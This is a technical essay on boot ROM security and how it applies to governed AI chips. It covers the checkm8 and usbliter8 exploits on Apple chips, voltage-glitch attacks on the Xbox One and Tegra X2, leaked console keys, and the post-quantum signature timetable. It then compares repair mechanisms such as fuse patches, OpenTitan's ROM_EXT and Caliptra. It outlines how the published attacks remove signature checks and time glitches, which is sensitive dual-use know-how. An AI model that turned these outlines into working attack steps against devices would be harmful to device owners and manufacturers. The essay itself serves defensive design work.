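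Pointer authentication therefore made the attackers do extra work but did not keep them out. People who use the published exploit don't have to repeat that work, and it finishes in under two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). Delaying attackers is very useful when the manufacturer can update the software in the meantime, but a boot ROM can't be updated, so the delay has to last as long as people use the chip.

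### From the boot ROM to the rest of the phone

Todesco helped write checkra1n, a jailbreak that uses checkm8 to remove Apple's restrictions on what software a phone can run. Checkra1n lets the phone start almost normally and takes over each boot stage just before it begins. When it reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, it changes the kernel's code in memory. Apple's hardware and software protections against such changes are not yet running at that point.

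An attacker can change the boot code a processor runs even though nobody can rewrite the boot ROM. *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), by the forensic software company Elcomsoft, describes the method for both exploits. The attacker copies part of the boot ROM into ordinary memory, removes the signature check from the copy, and changes the processor's memory map so that it reads the copy instead of the original. The boot ROM then accepts unsigned images through the same procedure as genuine ones, so Apple's restore software can install them.

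Making code permanent in silicon therefore protects it only while the attacker cannot control the memory map. A chip could lock the boot ROM's mapping in hardware before opening a USB port, but the lock would be another mechanism that has to be right the first time.

Removing features after an earlier attack did not help much either. Older Apple boot ROMs could send received data back to the host, which made it easy to read the chip's memory once an attacker had broken in. Apple removed this function from later versions, but the checkm8 exploit adds its own version of it.

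### What the Secure Enclave protects

Neither exploit directly gives an attacker the user's encrypted files. Since the A7, Apple's phone chips have included the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the encryption keys. The keys depend on both the user's passcode and the UID key, a secret unique to the chip. An attacker who controls the main processor still has to test each passcode guess through the Secure Enclave.

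Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) describes two obstacles to guessing. Timers delay successive attempts, and replay counters prevent an attacker from resetting the number of attempts by restoring an earlier state. Apple's threat model for the Secure Enclave also included a broken boot ROM. In a 2016 presentation, Apple explained that demoting a chip, which means switching it from its normal state to one that permits debugging, forces the Secure Enclave to use a different UID key. Existing data then becomes impossible to decrypt.

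That last measure works only against an attacker who demotes the chip. Usbliter8 can demote it, but can also start an unsigned bootloader without doing so.

How much data remains protected depends on the chip and on whether the attacker knows the passcode. The A5 and A6 have no Secure Enclave. On such older 32-bit devices, Elcomsoft's toolkit can recover the passcode, according to B2B Cyber Security's *iOS Extraction Toolkit 8 to extract iPhone and iPad*. On the later chips that checkm8 affects, the same toolkit can extract only limited data without the passcode.

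That extraction recovers data the phone needs before its owner first unlocks it after a restart. AppleInsider reported that this data included some email account credentials and authentication tokens, while almost everything else stayed encrypted. Entering DFU requires a restart, so even a phone that was unlocked when the attacker took it returns to the state before first unlock.

Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* notes that the published research does not show a compromise of the Secure Enclave on those chips. Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM may open new ways to attack the Secure Enclave. Private tools may already go further than the public ones. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-extraction tools, has told a US court that its customers used the same flaw to get into iPhones and reach evidence they could not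 otherwise get. This evidence could be the limited data described above, or Magnet could have had a second exploit for the Secure Enclave.

A governed AI chip could also use a separate security processor, but it would get less protection than Apple's Secure Enclave provides. The Secure Enclave benefits from the user's passcode, which an attacker usually doesn't know, whereas the owner of an AI chip would know any passcode. Isolation would still help protect keys that the owner should never see, such as the attestation key a chip uses to sign statements about its identity and firmware. If the security processor switched to a different attestation key whenever someone enabled debugging, an outside verifier could detect that the chip's state had changed.

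Keeping a key secret does not stop the main processor from running a forbidden computation, though. An iPhone with a broken boot ROM can keep its owner's files encrypted while running any operating system the attacker chooses. For a chip meant to enforce rules, running unauthorized software is the failure that matters. The security processor would need some control over the computation itself, for example by making the main processor stop unless the security processor keeps authorizing it. It would also need to measure the firmware independently, because compromised firmware can misreport its own identity.

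### A cable and a restart

Both attacks require physical access to the device. In their checkm8 advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that tracks software vulnerabilities, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion state that the attacker must connect the device to a computer and put it into DFU mode. Restarting the device removes the attacker's changes to the running software. Jailbreakers call such an exploit tethered because the user has to reconnect the cable after every restart. VPNCentral's *New usbliter8 BootROM exploit affects older Apple A12 and A13 devices* reports that the usbliter8 code repository uses the same term.

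Usbliter8 also needs special equipment, because a normal USB controller cannot send packets as malformed as the attack requires. Elcomsoft explains that even the controller on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a small hobbyist board, cannot send them, so the exploit bypasses it and has the board generate the electrical signals directly. This requirement may deter a casual thief, but anyone who can buy the board and load the published program onto it can meet it.

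These limits help a phone owner who suspects tampering, because restarting the phone removes an attacker's temporary control. As with the Tegra chips, the limits do little to stop an attacker who owns the device.

### Police tools and Apple's response

Forensic companies were involved with checkm8 early on. Todesco credited several people at Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools to police, as members of the checkra1n team. Trail of Bits wrote at the time that it would not be surprised if Cellebrite had already been using the flaw. Elcomsoft later built extraction software on checkm8 for iPhones, iPads, watches and Apple TVs. The software makes all its changes in temporary memory, so an examiner can repeat an extraction and check that the result is the same.

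Elcomsoft adopted usbliter8 within four weeks. On July 15, 2026, it published a modified version for the A12 that could read and write memory and start unsigned images in the usual format. The original could do less. Elcomsoft hoped others would adopt its version as a standard before incompatible ones spread.

Magnet had sued Paradigm Shift and a former engineer eight days earlier. The complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), alleges that the engineer worked on essentially the same capability at Magnet from November 2023 to November 2024. Magnet considers that capability a trade secret. According to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple and reduced the flaw's value to customers.

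If Magnet's account is right, at least one company knew of the flaw 19 months or more before the public did, and had a commercial reason to keep quiet. iPhone owners could not infer from the lack of a public exploit during those months that their boot ROM was secure. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reported in late July that a judge had ordered the exploit taken down, and *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (MacRumors, 2026) confirmed that Paradigm Shift had removed its post. By then the details had been public for about a month, and Elcomsoft had released its own version.

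Apple could do little for the phones already sold. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution to checkm8 and wrote that replacing the device was the only sure protection. Seven years later, Paradigm Shift, which says it coordinated with Apple's security team before publishing, gave owners of A12 and A13 devices much the same advice. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026) pointed out that the affected chips could still run Apple's latest iOS when the exploit came out, so many of those owners had no other reason to buy a new phone.

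## Failures that correct code does not prevent

Nvidia could have avoided the Tegra X1 flaw by adding a short check on a length, and Apple could have blocked usbliter8 by configuring a circuit that its chips already had. A root of trust can also fail when its code contains no error. An attacker may disturb the chip so that it runs correct code wrongly, may obtain a secret key, or may find a mathematical weakness in the signature scheme.

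### Two glitches in the Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM for more than twelve years. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a fault injection attack called Bliss. He briefly cut the chip's supply voltage at two chosen moments during the same boot.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains how the attack works. The boot ROM runs on a separate security processor and has only about 19 kilobytes of code, which had been heavily reviewed. Early in the boot, a loop sets up memory protection, one of the defenses the Tegra X1's boot ROM lacked. A glitch at this point made the processor skip the loop, so the protection never came on.

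Later, the boot ROM copies the header of the next boot stage from flash memory, where an attacker can change it. Gaasedelen's other glitch hit this copy and corrupted the values that the processor restores when the copying function ends, including the return address. The processor jumped into the header and ran the attacker's data as code. The boot ROM had been running with restricted privileges, but the glitch also corrupted saved registers that enforced the restriction, which gave the attacker full control.

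Microsoft had required both an RSA and an elliptic-curve signature on the next boot stage. Neither helped, because the attacker took over before the boot ROM checked them, as in the USB attacks on Nvidia's and Apple's chips.

Gaasedelen did not need a coding error, but the design helped him. Memory protection was off until the code turned it on, so skipping some instructions was enough to keep it off. When an OpenTitan chip starts, only code in the boot ROM can run, and that code has to allow anything else to run. If a glitch skips that step, the chip is more restricted than it should be. An attacker would instead have to make the processor do something it was not about to do, which is usually harder than making it skip a step.

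### Ten thousand attempts

Each glitch worked about 1 percent of the time. Both had to work in the same start, so the combined chance was:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

An attacker who tries 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and about 46,000 tries raise that chance to 99 percent. At an illustrative rate of one try per second, 46,000 tries would take less than 13 hours.

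Finding the right timing took far more work. Gaasedelen ran automated campaigns of 100,000 to several million restarts. Most of that work doesn't have to be repeated, because other people can start with his timings and adjust them for their own consoles.

A skilled hobbyist could obtain the equipment. According to Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM*, the attacker solders a microcontroller to the console's circuit board and removes some capacitors that would otherwise smooth out the voltage drops. The attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later One S or One X.

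Microsoft had planned for physical attacks. The Reset Glitch Hack, which TechSpot compares with Bliss, had already defeated the previous console, the Xbox 360. Pure Xbox (2026) attributes the Xbox One's long resistance to the measures that Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, described in a 2019 talk. One obstacle was the lack of working debug ports, which kept researchers from seeing what the boot ROM was doing. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that Gaasedelen had to develop his own tools to get around this. He inferred the boot ROM's progress from indirect signs, such as the chip's power use and its reads from flash memory.

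The attack also exposes the keys that decrypt the console's firmware and games. Microsoft cannot fix the affected consoles, because the weakness is in the boot ROM and in how the hardware responds to a voltage drop.

### An earlier attack on the Tegra X2

In 2021, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues broke the Tegra X2 with a single voltage glitch. The chip's boot ROM includes a bootloader for factory testing, which Nvidia disables by burning a fuse before the chip ships. The researchers disturbed the supply voltage while the boot ROM was checking whether to start this bootloader, and it started even though the fuse was burned. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges and copy the keys that decrypt later boot stages.

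The fuse worked as intended, but the boot ROM has to read it and act on it at every start, and an attacker can interfere with that step each time. Burning a fuse also doesn't remove the code it disables. A designer who puts test functions in mask ROM has to protect them for as long as anyone uses the chip, so it is safer to load them from outside at the factory instead.

### What hardware defenses have withstood

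One of the Xbox One's defenses against glitches was a random delay during boot. If a delay can have 100 different lengths, an attacker who counts from power-on will hit the right moment only about once in 100 tries. Gaasedelen got around this by timing his glitches from signals the chip gave off later in boot. A random delay therefore helps only if it comes after the last signal an attacker can observe and before the instruction under attack.

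The console also used error-correcting codes on the instructions it fetched. These codes can detect that an instruction changed on its way to the processor, but they do not help if the processor receives the right instruction but executes it wrongly.

Repeated checks force an attacker to land more glitches. If Bliss had needed a third glitch with the same 1 percent success rate, each try would have had a one in a million chance of success. At one try per second, the average wait would have grown from under three hours to more than eleven days, and a fourth glitch would have raised it to about three years. This calculation assumes the glitches succeed independently. Two identical checks next to each other may add little protection, because one slightly longer voltage drop could disrupt both.

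A glitch detector is a circuit that monitors the supply voltage and resets the chip when the voltage leaves its normal range. It must respond to a drop lasting a tiny fraction of a second but not to ordinary electrical noise. This is probably harder on an AI accelerator, whose power use rises and falls sharply, unless the security processor has its own power supply. Semiconductor Engineering does not list a glitch detector among the Xbox One's protections, so Bliss is not evidence for or against glitch detectors.

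Twelve years is longer than most AI chips are likely to stay competitive, so defenses as good as the Xbox One's might be enough for some purposes. However, a government that wanted to evade limits on AI chips could spend much more than a console researcher, and it can now start from Gaasedelen's published methods. It would also have reason to keep a successful attack secret. Paying a capable laboratory to attack a design before production is a better way to estimate how long it will last than relying on the Xbox One's record.

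### Decryption keys and signing keys

An attacker has to glitch each device separately, but a secret copied from one device may also work on others. On December 31, 2025, someone reportedly published keys from the boot ROM of Sony's PlayStation 5. The purpose of the leaked keys determines what an attacker can do with them.

Sony encrypts the console's bootloader, and every console needs a key to decrypt it, so a determined attacker may be able to extract that key from a console. To check a signature, the console needs only the public key that matches the signing key, so Sony can keep the signing key in its own facilities.

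If the published keys are decryption keys, people can use them to read the bootloader and look for mistakes. This helps attackers, because getting the code was also the hard part of finding the Tegra X1 flaw. But the console would reject a modified bootloader, because the change would invalidate the signature. Sony could use different decryption keys in new consoles, but existing consoles would keep the ones in their boot ROM.

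A leaked signing key would be much worse, because anyone who had it could sign firmware that every chip with the matching public key would accept.

For a governed AI chip, attestation could still reveal such firmware if the boot ROM hashed the code before running it and the signed statement included the hash. A verifier could then compare the hash with a list of official releases. A statement that gave only the signer's identity would look normal. The designer should also assume that the firmware will become public, and so should not rely on the owner being unable to read the code to enforce the rules. A leaked decryption key would then do little harm.

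### One secret in every Siemens controller

In the Siemens S7-1500 controllers in MITRE's catalog, the secret used to check firmware could also be used to produce it. All of the controllers held the same secret, so anyone who bought one had the means to forge firmware for the rest.

Storing the secret more securely would not have solved this, because the attacker only needs a working chip that will use the secret on request and does not have to read it.

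Public-key signatures avoid the problem because a device that can check a signature cannot create one. Attestation, however, requires each chip to hold a secret and sign with it. The manufacturer can limit the damage by giving every chip a different key. An owner who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip, and a verifier may notice if the same chip seems to be in two places. If all chips shared a key, the owner could use the key from one chip to forge attestations for an entire data center.

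### When the signature algorithm fails

A signature scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the signing key from the public key. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers into primes, and elliptic-curve signatures depend on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, and a mathematical discovery might make one of them easier for ordinary computers.

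An attacker who solved the mathematical problem that a chip's signature algorithm relies on could calculate the manufacturer's signing key without having to steal it. Switching to a new key of the same type would not help, because the attacker could calculate that one too. Every other manufacturer that used the algorithm would become vulnerable at the same time.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that each had separately found flaws in cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are mathematical, so they do not come from a mistake in any one product, and according to the joint statement they "have always existed". The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

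The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so nobody can tell from the statement whether a given chip is at risk. The statement does show that a weakness in widely used cryptography can go unnoticed long after manufacturers have built products around it. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A company can make that change in servers and software, but it has to replace any chip whose boot ROM can check only one kind of signature.

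The US National Security Agency (NSA) had made this point three days earlier. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency asked operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Keenan Skelly, founder of the security company Divergent Labs, told the publication that nobody had broken RSA and that the NSA's guidance was more urgent but not new. But she singled out roots of trust as the part that organizations would have to replace and that most had not budgeted for.

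### The US timetable

The NSA sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems, such as military and intelligence systems. It calls its list of approved post-quantum algorithms CNSA 2.0. Most of the dates below come from the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the dates specific to firmware signing. The dates for other federal systems come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on June 22.

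| Date | Requirement | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer CNSA 2.0 for firmware signing where available | National security |
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | National security |
| 2030 | Use only CNSA 2.0 for firmware signing | National security |
| December 31, 2030 | Phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | National security |
| December 31, 2030 | Use post-quantum methods to establish encryption keys | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems |
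| December 31, 2031 | Use post-quantum signatures | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems |
| December 31, 2031 | Use CNSA 2.0 algorithms throughout | National security |

The NSA allows exceptions to some of these dates. Its latest advisory came out 30 days before the January deadline for new purchases (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). None of the dates applies to AI chips sold to private companies, but a manufacturer that also wants government customers will have to meet them.

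The executive order allows an extra year for signatures. That makes sense for most systems, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it. For boot ROMs, however, signatures are more urgent than encryption. An AI chip bought today and used for five years will still be running in December 2031, and it will check signatures the same way it did on its first day.

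The manufacturer also cannot solve this by adding a post-quantum check to the first updatable stage, because an attacker who can forge the older signature can replace that stage with one that lacks the check. The NSA therefore expects that some systems will need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of the system changes. In conference slides on the agency's policy, Stern (2025) advised making all new hardware at least upgradable to full quantum resistance, and said this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust.

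### Designs that already support it

OpenTitan's boot ROM uses SPHINCS+, the scheme that NIST standardized as SLH-DSA, for its optional post-quantum check. Version 2 of Caliptra pairs its elliptic-curve signature with a different post-quantum scheme, either LMS or ML-DSA.

Some products on sale also support quantum-resistant signatures. *When a server patch means buying a new board* (2026) lists the iLO 7 management chip in HPE's recent servers, which supports them for server firmware, and Infineon's SLB 9672 security chip, which checks an extra signature on its own updates. Other parts of the same server, such as the storage controller, may check their updates differently, according to the guide. Buyers of AI accelerators should likewise ask which signatures the accelerator's own boot ROM can check, because it may not support the same ones as the server around it.

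Post-quantum signature algorithms do not all satisfy the same rules. The NSA accepts LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA for firmware but does not approve SLH-DSA for any use in national security systems. A chip that relied on OpenTitan's current post-quantum scheme would not meet the NSA's requirements for those systems.

### Choosing an algorithm for the life of the chip

ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer. Two results from 2026 make this difference matter more. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. Then, a few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published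 separate work on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. The company found no practical way to break either, but Otto quotes it as being "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

A software maker can reasonably choose ML-DSA and replace it if the mathematics behind it gets weaker. A hash-based scheme is the more cautious choice for a boot ROM that can never change, although LMS and XMSS make signing harder. An LMS key is a tree of many small keys, each of which can safely sign only once. Every signature reveals part of one small key, so signing two different releases with the same one helps a forger. The NSA requires signers for national security systems to use validated hardware, and warns that backups must not lead to a small key being reused. A manufacturer that restored an old backup and resumed signing could reuse a small key without any attacker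 being involved.

The tree can also run out of keys. A tree of height 20 has 2²⁰ small keys, enough for 1,048,576 signatures. That is plenty for a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year for all its chips. But if it signed a separate monthly authorization for each of 100,000 governed AI chips, it would use up the tree in less than eleven months. The manufacturer could reserve the LMS key for the first updatable stage and let that stage check the monthly authorizations with a separate, replaceable key.

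### Which repairs work for which failures

The first three repairs in the table can help chips that have already shipped only if the designer provided for them, for example with spare key slots or a second signature algorithm. New silicon helps only owners who replace their chips.

| Failure | Patch to the boot ROM code | New key | Different algorithm | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error, as in the Tegra X1 | Yes, if the patch takes effect before the faulty code runs | No | No | Yes |
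| Fault injection, as on the Xbox One | Partly, by adding repeated checks | Only to replace keys the attacker has copied | No | Partly, with detectors and safer default settings |
| Leaked decryption key | No | Yes, for later firmware | No | Yes |
| Leaked signing key | Only to replace a public key stored in the ROM | Yes, if the chip also stops accepting the old one | No | Yes |
| One secret shared by all devices, as in the S7-1500 | No | Yes, if each device can safely receive its own | Yes, by moving to public-key signatures | Yes |
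| Broken signature algorithm | Only if there is room for a complete new algorithm | No | Yes | Yes |

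## Ways to leave a boot ROM repairable

Nobody can rewrite mask ROM, but a designer can prepare for mistakes in it. The designer can let the chip read a correction in place of a faulty instruction, or move most of the code out of ROM into a stage that the manufacturer can replace. The designer must do either before the masks are final. Some of these provisions can correct chips that customers already have (field repair), while others can correct only chips that have not shipped yet (factory repair).

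### Fuse patches on the Tegra X1

A fuse patch is a correction, stored in fuses, that replaces chosen boot ROM instructions or data as the processor reads them. Switchbrew's *Fuses* documents Nvidia's version, ipatch, and the patches in the Nintendo Switch.

Early in each boot, the boot ROM copies a list of patches from the fuses into the ipatch hardware. Each entry contains an address and a two-byte replacement. Whenever the boot processor reads a listed address, the hardware returns the replacement instead of what is in the ROM.

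Two bytes can hold one short instruction. If a correction needs more, the replacement instruction calls a longer routine, which the boot ROM has also copied from the fuses. Of the twelve patches on a Switch, eight call routines, two replace a single instruction, and two change part of an encryption key.

Many of these patches adjust clocks, USB settings and the like, but one in the original consoles fixed a security error very similar to the one in recovery mode. When the chip wakes from sleep, the boot ROM copies a program into internal memory, and without the patch it does not check that the program will fit. The patch stops the chip if the program is 131,072 bytes or longer. Nvidia had therefore already found and fixed one unchecked length in this boot ROM, but not the one in the USB code.

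### The 255-byte repair

The patch for the USB flaw is one entry, 0x3B4D2100. The upper half is the address, halved and counted from the start of the boot ROM at 0x00100000:

0x3B4D × 2 = 0x769A

0x00100000 + 0x769A = 0x0010769A

The lower half, 0x2100, is an instruction that sets a register to zero. At this point in the code, the register supplies the upper byte of the length that the host requested. The largest possible request therefore changes as follows:

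- before the patch: 255 × 256 + 255 = 65,535 bytes
- after the patch: 0 × 256 + 255 = 255 bytes

The end of the stack is 28,672 bytes from the nearer USB buffer, and a 255-byte copy covers less than 1 percent of that distance.

Temkin had recommended limiting the length of each reply. The patch instead limits the requested length, which takes only one entry because all three faulty replies use it. The underlying mistake remains, so the boot ROM can still copy 255 bytes when the correct reply is two bytes long, which lets the host read some of the stack. A request for exactly 256 bytes also becomes a request for none. Neither problem is likely to matter much in recovery mode, and both are minor compared with losing control of the chip.

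The repair replaced an existing patch, which had kept the boot ROM from failing while it waited for the chip's other USB controller. There was little room to add a thirteenth patch, because the twelve entries and their routines take up 308 of the patch area's 320 bytes (2,560 bits).

For an earlier batch of repaired consoles, the factory instead burned a setting fuse that moved recovery mode to the other USB controller, which the boot ROM operates through a separate set of functions. A fuse that can turn off or reroute a risky feature takes only one bit, so designers should consider one for every feature that accepts outside data.

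Neither repair could be applied to consoles already sold, because the factory had blocked access to their patch fuses. Blocking access was sensible because the patches have an error-correcting code but no signature, so anyone who could burn new ones could use them to remove the boot ROM's signature check.

### Patching the patch loader

Mariko, the revised Tegra X1 in later Switch models, needed more patches than its boot ROM could load. Its first patch therefore changes the loader so that it continues in another part of the fuse memory when it reaches the end of the original patch area. The code that reads this first patch still has to be correct, because no patch is active when it runs.

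A patch can also add a defense. One of Mariko's patches fills unused memory with an instruction that loops forever, so if a glitch sends the processor there, it gets stuck instead of running leftover data. Another disables a function that was supposed to block reads of certain keys, because the boot ROM called it with the wrong arguments. Disabling it was safe only because the hardware already blocked those reads.

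Small corrections, such as limiting a length, clearing a pointer or resetting an address, would have fixed all the coding errors behind the attacks on Nvidia and Apple chips. A few hundred bytes of patches can therefore be very valuable, but they are not enough for a new signature algorithm or a rewritten USB driver.

### A small boot ROM and a replaceable first stage

To allow larger corrections, the designer can keep the boot ROM small and put most of the work in the first updatable stage. OpenTitan and Caliptra both do this, but they divide the work differently.

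| Stage | OpenTitan | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Does minimal setup and checks the next stage | Derives identity keys, produces certificates, handles debug requests and checks the firmware package |
| First updatable stage | Handles certificates and transfers of ownership, and checks the owner's bootloader | Takes over from the boot ROM and starts the runtime firmware |
| Next stage | The owner's bootloader | Runtime firmware, which provides security services to the rest of the chip |
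| Who signs the first updatable stage | The Silicon Creator | The manufacturer and the owner |

In OpenTitan, the first updatable stage, ROM_EXT, is the last software that can use the Creator's keys. It makes the Creator's memory unwritable before it starts the owner's code. The owner can request some services from it, such as transferring ownership, by leaving a message in memory and restarting the chip.

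ROM_EXT also provides a rescue mode, so the Creator can fix errors in that mode with a new release. The boot ROM has only a more basic mode for loading software onto an empty chip. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, this mode starts only if certain pins have the right values and no fuse has disabled it. A manufacturer could use it in the factory and then burn the fuse. The Tegra and Apple recovery modes would have benefited from this option. However, once the fuse was burned, nobody could restore a chip if both stored copies of ROM_EXT were damaged.

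Caliptra's boot ROM does more. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, every firmware package starts with an unsigned section containing 16,588 bytes of keys and signatures. The boot ROM has to process these fields before it has verified any of them. Nearly all have a fixed size, which at least leaves an attacker few lengths to manipulate.

A short signed header follows this section. It contains a hash of a table of contents, which lists one hash for the first updatable stage and another for the runtime firmware. The boot ROM can therefore verify both programs by checking the signatures on the header. This saves time, but the boot ROM then verifies more of the firmware than OpenTitan's does.

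Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign firmware. CHIPS Alliance explains that the manufacturer signs to vouch for the firmware, while the owner signs so that a device installs only updates the owner has authorized. On a governed AI chip, the owner could not install their own firmware but could refuse to sign a repair. OpenTitan's signature check on ROM_EXT does not give the device owner this veto.

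A designer counting a chip's permanent code also has to include its other ROMs. In CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the ROM of Caliptra's companion controller reads the fuses and passes values such as the manufacturer's key hash to Caliptra. If that ROM passed the wrong hash, Caliptra could verify firmware against the wrong keys even though its own code worked correctly.

Several companies can use the same Caliptra code. According to CHIPS Alliance slides (2025), a consortium governs its boot ROM, first updatable stage and runtime firmware. A shared boot ROM can get more review than a private one, but a mistake that reviewers miss could affect chips from every company that used that version.

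A replaceable stage can fix its own errors and those of any stage it starts. It can't fix the boot ROM, but it can sometimes keep attackers from reaching a flaw there, as Cisco's update did. That fails if attackers can use the flaw before the new stage runs.

### Locking part of an updatable stage

The Creator can normally replace all of ROM_EXT, but OpenTitan lets the manufacturer fix one section of it for life. The factory burns a hash of the section into a fuse field (referenced in OpenTitan's *immutable_rom_ext_section_test.c*), and another fuse makes the boot ROM enforce it. Every later release of ROM_EXT must then include an identical copy of the section, so even someone with the signing key cannot change it.

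Source code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* shows that this section checks and adjusts the memory protection, then makes the secrets behind the chip's attestation keys read-only. It also derives the chip's first identity key and compares it with the factory certificate. It then measures the rest of ROM_EXT by hashing it and mixes the hash into the next attestation key.

This matters most if someone steals the Creator's signing key and installs a version of ROM_EXT that ignores the rules. The locked section measures ROM_EXT before it runs, so that version gets a different attestation key and cannot pass for an official release.

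The lock also gives the manufacturer more time to finish the code. Code in mask ROM has to be ready before the masks are made, but the factory can burn the hash much later and use a different one for the next production run. The manufacturer can therefore correct an error in the section on new chips without a respin. Chips that have already shipped keep the old hash, so the error is as permanent on them as one in the boot ROM.

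### Signed patches loaded at every boot

OpenTitan's locked section and its replaceable ROM_EXT both need rewritable storage. A separate OpenTitan chip can have flash memory built in, but advanced manufacturing processes may not support it, and makers of AI accelerators generally use such processes. For a root of trust inside a larger chip, OpenTitan therefore proposes signed fuse patches for a second ROM. The base ROM, which nobody can patch, loads them at every start:

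1. It finds the newest patch in the fuses.
2. It checks the signature, and tries the previous patch if the check fails.
3. It copies the replacement code into working memory and the addresses into matching hardware.
4. It computes a hash of what it copied and compares it with the hash from the signature check.
5. It turns the patch on, locks it against changes and starts the second ROM.

The fourth step catches code that changed between the check and its use, for instance because of a glitch during the copy.

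A patch can redirect up to 32 places in the second ROM, each between 4 and 32 bytes long. If a correction doesn't fit, the replacement jumps to a longer routine. The jump needs a processor register that the surrounding code isn't using, so OpenTitan recommends reserving one when compiling the ROM. A team that didn't reserve one might later be unable to make a particular correction safely.

The signature takes up a lot of fuse space. With an elliptic-curve signature, a patch needs 4 bytes for its header, 256 for the table of addresses and 96 for the signature. That total of 356 bytes, before any replacement code, is more than the Tegra X1's entire patch area. A post-quantum ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, which would raise the total to 4,887. OpenTitan left post-quantum signatures out of the proposal partly for lack of space. If an attacker could forge the elliptic-curve signatures and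 burn fuses, they could use the patch mechanism to change the second ROM.

If patches are signed, the manufacturer can leave the patch fuses usable after the chip ships. A program on the chip checks a new patch, burns it into the fuses, and marks it valid only after checking the result. If the power fails partway through, the boot ROM uses the last good patch. Each new patch needs unused fuse space. OpenTitan expects manufacturers to apply nearly all patches in the factory and advises them to minimize field patching.

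A patch could also be stored in ordinary flash, which has far more room. But the owner could erase the patch, so the chip would need a permanent record, such as a burned fuse, that it must not start without it.

### What runs before the patch

Some code always has to run before any patch can take effect, as MITRE notes in CWE-1310, so whether a flaw is repairable depends on whether the faulty code runs before or after the patches load. The Tegra X1's boot ROM loaded its fuse patches before starting recovery mode, so one patch entry could fix the flaw there. The same entry would have had no effect if recovery mode had started first.

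OpenTitan's proposal has a risk of this kind. If someone requests debugging at power-on, the base ROM exchanges messages with an outside computer to determine whether to allow it, and does so before loading any patch. A patch therefore couldn't fix an error in the code for this exchange, which handles data from someone the chip doesn't yet trust.

Engineers may need early debugging when a chip fails before reaching the patch loader. But the designer could allow it only on test chips and have production chips load their patches before enabling debugging. More generally, the base ROM should do as little as possible before the patch check and avoid reading anything from outside the chip.

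### Spare key slots

A chip can recover from the theft of a signing key only if it already accepts another key and can revoke the stolen one.

OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes different protections for the public keys and their status. The factory locks the fuses that contain the keys, because an attacker who changed more bits from 0 to 1 might be able to weaken a key. It leaves the status fuses writable so that a chip in use can still revoke a key. ROM_EXT has to lock access to the status fuses before it starts the owner's code. Otherwise, malicious software could revoke every key and make the chip unusable.

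Revoking a stolen key in the field can help an owner who installs the update before an attacker reaches the chip. But an owner who wants to use the key can refuse the update and install forged firmware.

The factory locks the key fuses, so the spare keys must be programmed before then. The root key design reserves one of the four slots of each type for a test key, which leaves three for products. The manufacturer must create the matching signing keys before it ships the first chip. It should store them in separate places, because if a thief took all of them, the manufacturer would have no safe key to switch to.

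Caliptra fits more keys into less fuse space by using a single 48-byte hash to cover a list of four elliptic-curve keys and a second list of either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. The boot ROM checks the lists against this hash, then confirms that the key in use has not been revoked. Revoking a key takes one fuse bit.

LMS keys may need more slots because each key can make only a limited number of signatures. Caliptra's LMS signatures use a tree with 15 levels, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures per key and 1,048,576 across all 32 keys. In practice there may be fewer than 32 slots. CHIPS Alliance's *rom fuses* notes that storing the revocation bits redundantly, to guard against faulty fuses, would leave 16 or fewer unless the hardware provides the redundancy.

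### Requiring two signature algorithms

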